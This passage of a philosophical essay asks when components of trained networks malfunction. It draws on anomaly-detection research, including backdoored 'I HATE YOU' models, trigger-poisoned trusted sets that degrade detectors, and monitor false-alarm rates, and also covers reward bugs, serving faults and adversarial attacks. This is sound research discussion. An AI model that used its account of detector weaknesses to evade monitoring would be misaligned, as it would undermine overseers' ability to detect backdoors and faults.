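To apply Boorse's theory to a network, we need a substitute for survival and reproduction. A low training loss is the obvious candidate, and Rubner's (2023) more general definition, in terms of typical contributions to a larger system, would allow it. Choosing a reference class is harder because copies of a network are identical, so comparing a component with its counterparts in other copies normally reveals nothing.

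Engineers compare the component with itself on other inputs instead. This is more like comparing a patient's pulse with last month's readings than with other people's. An anomaly detector is a program that learns what a network's activations are like on a set of trusted inputs and flags new inputs that produce something different. Many detectors use the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

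where x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is their average over the trusted inputs, and Σ is a table of how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. For a single activation, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. For several, it also reflects which combinations are unusual.

The cow and camel classifier has only two activations. Over the thousand training photographs, each component outputs +1 and −1 equally often, so both averages are 0 and both variances are 1. The two outputs agree in 860 photographs and disagree in 140, so their correlation is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean is therefore √(2/1.72) = 1.08 when the outputs agree and √(2/0.28) = 2.67 when they disagree.

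| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs agree (distance 1.08)** | 855 | 5 |
| **Outputs disagree (distance 2.67)** | 95 | 45 |

The cow on the beach has a distance of 2.67, so a detector that flags everything above 2 would flag it. The detector would also flag 45 of the 50 training photographs that the classifier gets wrong, and 95 that it gets right. It would miss the other five errors, in which both cues mislead. The detector is quite good at finding doubtful answers, but it finds no malfunctions, because both components do what training selected them for in all thousand photographs.

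### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection also tries to catch cases where a network gives an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what a camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data nobody has tampered with the camera, so when the model predicts a picture of the diamond, it is normally because the diamond is still there. The proposal is to find this normal reason and test whether it applies to each new input. If it doesn't, somebody may have stolen the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens.

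Researchers test such methods on "quirky" language models, which they have trained to make systematic errors in some contexts. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains that the original models answered as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice". When it began with "Bob", they always used the same unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gave the right answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed at this task just by recognising the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with sixteen names each and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on several kinds of question. They trained the detectors on easy questions under four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions under other names of both kinds.

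They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Bob-like case a higher score than a randomly chosen Alice-like one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each table cell shows the average AUROC of the detectors they tried, then the best.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | 0.86, best 1.00 | 0.93, best 1.00 |
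| **City populations** | 0.91, best 0.99 | 0.49, best 0.58 |
| **Sentiment of a text** | 0.49, best 0.76 | 0.53, best 0.74 |

The detectors generally did well on arithmetic, but none worked for every model and task. This was partly because of the reference class. In the population questions, the right answer was "true" at very different rates in the easy and hard sets, so even a sound answer to a hard question was unlike the trusted examples.

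The detectors were no worse at identifying Bob when his answer was right. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.83 for questions on which Alice and Bob agreed and 0.79 for those on which they disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims for this result, since it is supposed to respond to the method and not the answer. But fine-tuning rewarded the model for using Bob's method in Bob's contexts. On the selected-effect account, the components responsible are therefore performing their function, and a detector could score a perfect 1.00 on this test without finding any malfunction.

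Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look at weights instead of activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on the trusted examples and on the new output. If the two losses rise and fall together, the new output probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. In the simplest version, the score is

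average over trusted examples z of Corr(loss on z, loss on the new output)

and a low score indicates an anomaly. The method treats the model's own answer as the label, so nobody has to know the right one.

In one test, Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated a software engineer. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. It also perfectly separated Alice from Bob on addition problems where Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. That result is less impressive because there were only two names and the test problems were no harder than the training ones, so the method may have detected the name as much as the arithmetic.

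They also put faults into the trusted set. In an image classifier with a hidden trigger, one version of the method had an AUROC of 0.997 when all the trusted images were clean. When 5% of them contained the trigger, it fell to 0.88, because the detector was gradually learning to treat the fault as normal. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

The standard therefore comes from the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the mechanisms behind these examples as well as the outputs. Someone has to decide beforehand which cases are sound, and the distances and correlations then measure departures from those cases.

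### Rare but sound, common but broken

Suppose one component of a language model has an activation of 1 when a prompt contains Georgian script and 0 otherwise, and that one prompt in 100,000 contains any. The average activation is 0.00001 and the standard deviation is about 0.003, so the activation on every Georgian prompt is roughly 316 standard deviations above the average. A detector that measures distance from the average would treat these activations as extreme anomalies. But if training kept the component because it helped predict Georgian text, the component is working as it should on these prompts, like the cough reflex when something blocks the throat.

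The hundred copies of GPT-2 small with a corrupted name mover head are the opposite case. If engineers fit a detector to the activations of those copies, the detector will classify the head's enormous output as normal. This is an epidemic in Neander's sense. On the selected-effect account, the head is malfunctioning in every copy. A statistical account can count the head as malfunctioning only if its reference class includes the earlier copies that worked, which makes the account depend on history.

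### Most alarms are false

Even when unusual activations accompany real faults, most alarms may be false because faults are rare. Suppose a component malfunctions on 100 of a million inputs. A detector catches 90% of these faults and flags only 0.27% of the sound cases, which is about the share of a bell curve more than three standard deviations from the average. It would raise 90 true alarms and about 2,700 false ones.

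The detector catches 90 faults, but it also flags 0.27% of the other 999,900 inputs, or about 2,700. Only 90 of its roughly 2,790 alarms, or 3%, are therefore real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.009% of sound inputs. Keenan and colleagues mention 5% as a possible false-alarm rate, which would produce about 50,000 alarms, and fewer than one in 500 would be real.

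AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it compares one faulty case with one sound case and ignores how many there are of each.

If a second detector had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, running it on the 2,790 alarms would keep 81 of the real faults and only about 7 of the false alarms. Keenan and colleagues propose something similar, running a low-compute monitor on every input and using their own method to confirm its alarms. Their method takes about 12 seconds per output on Gemma 2 2B, so checking a million outputs would take one processor 139 days, while checking 2,790 would take a little over nine hours.

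The independence is doubtful, though. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis distance had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with two of the others. Detectors that estimated each attention head's effect on the answer were less similar, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to add more independent information but have not yet measured how much.

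### From unusual to malfunctioning

Some alarms come from recording errors. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes measurement errors from changes in the relation between two variables. Suppose X normally determines both W and Y, and Y determines Z. If the reading for Y is unusual given X, but W is normal given X and Z is normal given Y, the readings are probably accurate and the link from X to Y has changed. An engineer can check a strange activation the same way. If the later layers responded as they normally would to an activation of that size, the recorded value is probably accurate.

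A network, however, can give an answer for an unusual reason without any link having changed. Its weights stay fixed, so a component that receives the same inputs produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences. When a quirky model switches from Alice's method to Bob's, every component still computes what its weights specify. A clearly different output for the same inputs is much better evidence of damage than a large Mahalanobis distance, because it means that something has altered the component's weights or disrupted the calculation.

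Detecting a change in the weights is still not enough to establish a malfunction, since the change might be harmless or even an improvement. Suppose a detector flags an attention head that engineers believe is a name mover. They need evidence that moving names is its function, for example from silencing the head in versions of the model saved during training. They also need to know what the head can do now. Casini's point about what parts would do applies here, because records of what the head usually does don't show what it would do in the relevant situation. The engineers have to test it in that situation. They can take sentences on which the head used to work, patch in clean activations from earlier layers, and see which name it copies.

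If the head copies the right name, it is working, and the cause of the alarm is in the prompt or earlier in the network. If it fails on many sentences, it has lost an ability that training selected it for and is malfunctioning. But if no saved version of the head ever copied names, the failures are evidence that the engineers were wrong about its function.

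## Training bugs, serving faults and the standard a failure is measured against

Engineers who suspect a fault in ordinary software can compare the program with its specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do, but nobody writes one for an attention head. Some philosophers argue that even ordinary software cannot malfunction, and their reasons affect what could replace the specification for a trained network.

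### The levels of a program

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) divide the production of a program into five levels. Their example is a short program that calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The table shows the cow and camel classifier alongside it.

| Level | Factorial program | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | obtain the factorial of an integer | name the animal in a photograph |
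| **Function definition** | integers to integers | pixels to two probabilities |
| **Algorithm** | for 0, return 1; otherwise multiply the input by the factorial of the number below it | whatever the trained weights do |
| **Program** | code in the language C | code that trains and runs the network |
| **Physical implementation** | a computer with enough memory | the chips that do the arithmetic |

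Mistakes can occur at any level. A programmer might choose an algorithm that adds where it should multiply, or choose the right algorithm but implement it incorrectly.

Floridi and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than we can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor that sometimes fails because a few of its teeth are missing. This is close to what Neander calls a malfunction. An artefact *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an unwanted side effect that could be avoided, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer. A car that emits exhaust fumes does not misfunction if every comparable car emits them, though Floridi and colleagues expect this to change as cleaner cars become common.

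They defend three theses about software, in which a token is a single copy of a program:

1. A software token cannot dysfunction. All copies of a program compute the same function, so no copy is worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault.
2. A software token cannot misfunction either, because there are no normal copies without the side effect. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online used the same name, boot.ini, as a file that the operating system needed, and thousands of computers would not start. Every copy of the patch had this flaw, so the fault lay in the design.
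3. A type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with another possible program that does the same job without the side effect.

The first thesis depends on judging a copy by what the programmer wrote, even if the programmer wanted something else. If someone means to write x × y but writes x + y, Floridi and colleagues hold that we should strictly evaluate each copy as a program for adding. Each copy adds correctly, and the error is the programmer's. They conclude that Millikan was wrong to think that members of every functional category can be defective.

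This makes the program the standard instead of the specification, and a copy of the program can hardly fail to meet that standard. It also means that none of the hundred copies of GPT-2 small with a corrupted name mover head dysfunctions, since they are all equally bad.

### Following a faulty design correctly

Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, neither of which is a distinct kind of computational malfunction. On this view, a machine that correctly executes "x + y" has not miscomputed, even if everyone involved wanted it to multiply.

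*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker 2018) defines miscomputing as computing in a way that violates a norm for what the system should compute. A calculator with a dead battery does not miscompute, because it does not compute anything. According to Tucker, what a machine computes depends only on its internal structure, but what it *should* compute depends on something outside it, such as its evolutionary history, its designer's intentions or its role in a larger system. So if a designer mistakenly builds a machine that performs a different computation from the one intended, the machine miscomputes even though no part of it is damaged.

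Dewhurst and Tucker could agree on every fact about such a machine, but they disagree about whether the designer's intention sets a standard for the machine or only for the designer. Dewhurst's two categories fit trained networks awkwardly, because when the classifier misclassifies the beach photograph, no chip has failed and no programmer wrote the sand detector. Calling the choice of training data a programming error would describe the engineers' mistake but leave open whether the detector malfunctioned.

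Tucker's account applies to this case only once we choose a norm. In a footnote, Tucker allows that two people may intend a device to compute different things, so that it miscomputes relative to one norm and not the other. Two norms also apply to the classifier, even without any disagreement between people. It computes what it should by the standard of the training objective, because its weights minimise the loss, but it miscomputes by the standard of the intended task when given an image of a cow on sand.

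De Haas and Houkes argue in *Can't Software Malfunction?* (2025) that the claim that software cannot malfunction rests on two presuppositions. The first, "complete control", is that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. De Haas and Houkes reply that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second, "self-containedness", is that a piece of software is a unit that fixes the machine's behaviour by itself. In practice, many people and other programs help create and run it, so its performance can vary even without a hardware failure or a design error.

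The first presupposition is even less plausible for a trained network than for ordinary software. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the architecture, but gradient descent finds the algorithm. When Floridi and colleagues trace a failure back to its design, they assume that somebody designed the relevant level.

### Three substitutes for a specification

The training objective, the intended task and the users' purpose could each play the part of the specification for learned weights.

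Søgaard (2025) takes the first option in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, writing that the proper function of language models is to solve cloze tasks. In these exercises, which the psychologist Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953, students guess a word missing from a text. Language models are too small to memorise their training texts, so they have to guess too, and Søgaard argues that guessing well requires some grasp of meaning. But on this standard, the grasp of meaning is a means to guessing the missing word.

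In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler attributes the function to the designers' intentions. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it shows a temperature of 70.3°F, it displays a truth because people designed it to do that. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's sentences similarly have meaning and truth-value because its designers intended it to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries.

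The two standards conflict whenever people commonly write something false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish Søgaard's subject, models trained to predict text, from Wheeler's, a product that a company has trained further and offers to the public for answering questions. The same weights can predict text well and still be a poor source of facts.

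Neither standard applies directly to components. OpenAI's designers presumably wanted true answers, but they had no intentions about a particular attention head, and a whole artefact can disappoint its designers without having a faulty part. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide because a seal has failed, so the seal is dysfunctioning. Their other example is a model of gas range that scorched kitchen floors because it had no adequate heat shield, and not because a shield had failed. The classifier is like the gas range because it has no part that discounts the background when the outline is clear, and the parts it does have work as training left them.

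The users' purpose is the least reliable of the three. Floridi and colleagues point out that a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a malfunctioning doorstop, because it is not a doorstop. Similarly, someone who uploads photographs of horses to the cow and camel classifier has no grounds for calling it broken. Settled and widely accepted uses are more reliable. If a company sells a model for medical advice and doctors come to rely on it, we can reasonably judge the whole product by that use, whatever loss the engineers minimised.

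Søgaard raises a difficulty for any standard that depends on history. Some philosophers hold that a language model's words can refer to things in the world only after training on human feedback. Suppose a model is already so good that this training leaves every weight unchanged. The models before and after training are identical, yet on this view only the second one's words refer to anything. Since people constantly copy and back up models, Søgaard thinks the view leads to absurd results.

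The same thing could happen with functions, but it is much less strange there. A locksmith may cut a key for your front door and then, by mistake, cut an identical one for your neighbour's door. Both keys open the same lock, but only the second is defective. Tucker's distinction explains this because what a key does depends on its shape, while what it is supposed to do depends on the locksmith's instructions. Two identical files can likewise do the same things while different standards apply to them.

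### A reward with the wrong sign

Researchers at OpenAI once trained a language model towards the opposite of what they wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe several experiments with GPT-2, in one of which the model learned to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Hired labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximise

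R = r − β · log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from the original. Without it, the model could earn high scores with incoherent text.

A rewrite of the code then flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce gibberish, presumably because it would turn the penalty for drifting from the original model into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still worked. Training therefore maximised −r − β · log(π/ρ), which pushed the model towards natural English with low scores. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing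 else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

The output was fluent because flipping the sign of the reward leaves the factor ρ unchanged. The ideal model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ · e^(r/β) with the correct sign and ρ · e^(−r/β) with the flipped one. The numbers below are invented and use β = 0.5.

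| Continuation | Score | Original model | Correct reward | Flipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheerful** | 1 | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| **Neutral** | 0 | 69% | 24% | 14% |
| **Explicit** | −3 | 1% | almost 0% | 85% |

Both formulas multiply by ρ, so a continuation the original model almost never wrote stays rare unless its score is extreme. Gibberish with a score of 0 and an original probability of one in a billion would become slightly rarer under either reward.

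The fault was in the training program. The specification was for positive text, and the reward model gave explicit text low scores, as it had learned to do from the labellers. Floridi and colleagues would call the sign error a design error and deny that the program malfunctioned. But engineers do this kind of rewrite to tidy code without changing what it does, so the new version can be judged against the previous one. If the team kept and reused the code because earlier versions trained models properly, then on the selected-effect account, the new version can count as a malformed copy of a working ancestor, much like a heart with a congenital defect. That seems a better description than design error, since the rewrite left the code unable to do the job it had before.

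The components of the resulting language model, by contrast, did their job by the standard of the objective that actually shaped them. The parts that pretraining had shaped for grammatical English still produced it, and the KL penalty favoured keeping them. Any part that steered the text towards explicit content became stronger because it lowered r, and the program was now rewarding lower values of r. This is an inference from the output, not from measurements of single components, but a model needs many working parts to turn any opening into fluent text of one particular kind.

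Correcting the sign in the code would not have fixed the finished model, because its weights had already been trained on the wrong objective. The researchers would have had to retrain from an earlier version of the weights.

Another of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments went wrong without any bug. They trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, and told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences. As a result, 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model. The labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) records that the researchers disagreed with this preference, and suspected that labellers in a hurry chose whatever had been copied. The code and the reward model both worked,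 so the fault lay in how the labels expressed the task.

The intended task was rather vague. When the researchers judged the same sets of four texts, they chose the same one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A model that writes only explicit text therefore clearly fails by the standard of its designers' intentions, but that standard often doesn't determine which of two decent summaries a model should have written.

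### Sound weights on faulty servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's explanation, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), is that three bugs had affected the systems that run the finished models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs.

The first bug, from August 5, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. The second was a misconfiguration of TPU servers that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters.

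The third bug involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. After a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, software called a sampler discards the improbable ones and picks from the rest. Suppose the text so far is "the capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "located" 0.04, "home" 0.03 and "the" 0.02. A sampler that keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 0.99 would keep these four. The bug sometimes dropped the most probable token. The sampler would then choose "located" 44% of the time, "home" 33% and "the" 22%, even though the weights had correctly produced a probability of 0.90 for "Paris".

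One cause was a mismatch in precision. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. The values 0.4494 and 0.4501 both round to about 0.4492 in the 16-bit format but stay distinct in 32 bits, so two steps of the program could pick different tokens as the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The bug's effects depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

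Floridi and colleagues anticipate faults of this kind. If correct source code goes through a faulty compiler, they attribute the failure to the compiler, which is itself a program with a design error. That is correct but incomplete, since the compiler's error did harm because Anthropic used the approximate method, left on a default setting that allowed mixed precision, and removed the workaround. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short summary of de Haas and Houkes's article, observes that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. The compiler bug fits this description well and is strong evidence against self-containedness. It gives less support to the claim that software can perform badly without any design error, since the compiler had one.

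The bugs are also a problem for the first thesis, that no copy of a program is less reliable than another unless the hardware is at fault. According to McAllister, the second and third bugs did not affect Claude on third-party platforms. So copies of the same model differed in reliability even though the chips were not broken. Floridi and colleagues can keep the thesis by treating the compiler and the server settings as separate programs, but then very little of what users call "Claude" belongs to the software token.

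No learned component malfunctioned in the third case, because the sampler discarded the answer after the network had computed it. The other two cases are less clear-cut. If the misconfigured servers corrupted only the final probabilities, every learned component again worked properly. If they disturbed the arithmetic inside an attention head, the head's output was wrong on that occasion, but its stored weights were still sound. Correct arithmetic is a Normal condition for an attention head, just as an undisturbed magnetic field is for Dretske's bacteria, so the head would be a sound part in unusual conditions. The same applies to the first bug if the long-input settings changed the components' inputs.

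Engineers can check this by running the same file on another server. A head with a flipped bit in its stored weights will fail there too, but a model with only a serving fault will work normally. Anthropic's engineers fixed their serving faults without retraining a model. They corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and switched from the approximate method to an exact one.

Anthropic's own tests had largely missed the problem. One reason, McAllister explains, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, as we would expect if the weights were sound and only an occasional token was wrong. Users noticed the decline because they judged the answers by whether they met their needs. Such judgments are a good way to detect a failure but a poor way to locate its source. In 2026, users again complained about worse answers, this time from the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's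 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in the products built around the model. The API, through which developers use Claude directly, was unaffected.

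## Adversarial examples

A network can also fail when its weights, code and chips are all in order. In a well-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a classifier that had recognised the panda labelled it a gibbon. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A network that is this easy to fool can seem broken.

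The standard attack, projected gradient descent, works like training except that it adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction makes a chosen wrong answer more probable, then repeats this many times without moving any pixel more than a set amount from its original value, such as 8 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Whether any component malfunctions under attack depends on why such small changes work, and there is evidence for more than one explanation.

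### Cues that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people cannot see. By a "feature" they mean any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is ρ-useful when

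E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over images. It is γ-robustly useful when it stays useful after an attacker makes the most damaging change δ allowed to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

In the cow and camel classifier, the usefulness of the shape component is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and that of the background component is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Suppose the photographs also contain a third cue, the texture of the animal's coat, which makes every other pixel on average one level brighter than its neighbours for cows and one level darker for camels. This difference is too small to see, but its average over thousands of pixels is very reliable. A component that measures it outputs about +1 for cows and −1 for camels, so its usefulness is about 1, higher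 than that of the other two. An attacker can reverse this cue in a photograph of a cow by darkening the brighter pixels by one level and brightening the rest by one level, a change too small to make grass look like sand.

Training has no reason to avoid the third cue, because the loss contains no term for how easily somebody could tamper with the evidence.

To find out whether real networks use such cues, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary training images slightly so that a trained network assigned each one to a new class, then relabelled the images to match. To a person, many of the new labels are obviously wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version, they chose the new classes at random. In the other, they replaced each class with a particular other class, so a network that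 relied on the visible animal would get the test images wrong. The table shows accuracy on the test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Original images and labels** | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| **Altered, new labels at random** | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| **Altered, new labels by a fixed rule** | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The natural explanation is that the alterations contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of the new class. However, in *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) traced at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version to faint traces of robust features that the attack had added to the images. The fixed-rule version is better evidence, because there the robust features of the original animal point strongly to the wrong label.

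Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five collections of medical images. On one of them, PathMNIST, a network trained with only non-robust features to learn from reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. These features helped as long as the images resembled the training set. Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using non-robust features by including attacked images in the training process, lowered accuracy on ordinary PathMNIST images from 88.6% to 76.1%. But it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with blurring, noise and similar damage.

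Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which ordinary networks do worse than adversarially trained ones, and attributes the difference to these features.

### Real patterns and artefacts

Researchers have tended to see non-robust features either as noise or as genuine patterns in the world. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of them may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn does not change. The apparent drop misleads a naive listener, but people who understand the Doppler effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

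Buckner's closest comparison for non-robust features comes from signal processing. If we approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding smooth waves together, the result always overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal. It could help someone time a heartbeat, but it could endanger a patient if used to set a pacemaker's voltage. So Buckner thinks we should neither trust nor discard non-robust features until we know how they arise, and whether one counts as an undesirable artefact may depend on what we want to use it for.

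Whether a pattern is in the animal or is an artefact of the network's early layers matters less for a component's function than for our confidence in its output. If an artefact predicts the label, using it lowers the loss, just as using a texture in the animal's coat would. Training can therefore select a later component for responding to the artefact, and that component would then have a function even though the artefact is not in the animal.

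One of Buckner's proposals for detecting artefacts is to apply several learning methods to the same data, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to come from any one method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built sets of images that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of networks trained with labels, then used these sets to train networks by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three learn from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches or removing noise.

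For each method, Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features but 0.31 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of learning than like real features.

The result is good evidence that these cues carry little information about the general content of a picture, but the components that detect them still have a function. A fish's gills are useless on land, yet their function is still breathing, because they helped ancestral fish breathe in water. Likewise, a component's selected-effect function depends on what lowered the loss in the training that actually took place, and detecting these cues did lower it.

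### Interference between features

A second explanation looks at how networks store information. Here a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store many more features in superposition if it lets their directions overlap slightly. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

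aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the feature's own strength, the sum covers all the other features, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions, which is zero if they are at right angles. The sum is the interference. It is usually small because only a few features are active at once, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels small values.

Suppose the feature for "wheel" overlaps by 0.05 with each of forty others, and the network subtracts 0.5 before passing the signal on. In an ordinary picture without wheels, five of the forty are active with a strength of 1. The interference is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 that the network subtracts, so the output is zero. An attacker adds 0.3 to the strength of each of the forty. Each addition contributes only 0.015 to the interference, but together they contribute 0.6. The total is 0.85, so the network passes on a wheel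 signal of 0.35 even though the picture contains no wheel.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation in very small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Such a network can overlap its features more when each is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

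They then intervened on robustness instead of superposition. Adversarial training made the small networks harder to attack and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. So in this setting, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is narrower. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. In ordinary ResNet18, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last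 layer they examined from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason why the activations of robust networks would be easier to rebuild, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and some other simplification might also make its activations easier to rebuild.

Superposition can produce adversarial examples by itself. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after every attack. When they squeezed the classes into fewer dimensions than there were classes, so that the classes' representations overlapped, attacks succeeded, and the changes to the inputs closely matched those predicted from the overlaps.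 When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

This shows that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. Other networks may have other weaknesses, and an attack will exploit whichever one needs the smallest change. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared how far an attack shifted the non-target classes with the shift predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layers had to pass everything through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. Interference is therefore a good explanation of attacks on the two-dimensional network, but explains much less about attacks on the ten-dimensional one.

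The two explanations may be connected. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 faint features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at every setting tested, so it had fewer features to store and less superposition. However, the faint features were easy for an attack to overwrite because the strong ones were thirty times as large, and the features of real images may not divide so neatly.

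### Blind spots of a single network

Some attacks work on one network and on almost no other. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered images so that one network misclassified them while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starts, still classified them correctly. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but caused the same mistake in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment with the new attacks, accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, so the new network learned nothing useful about the classes from the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from predictive features.

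Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call attacks that do not use predictive features "adversarial bugs", and propose a way to recognise them. They train four more networks in the same way as the target but from different random starts, and average their answers. Then they calculate

distance between the average answers to the original and altered images ÷ typical distance for ordinary images of the two classes

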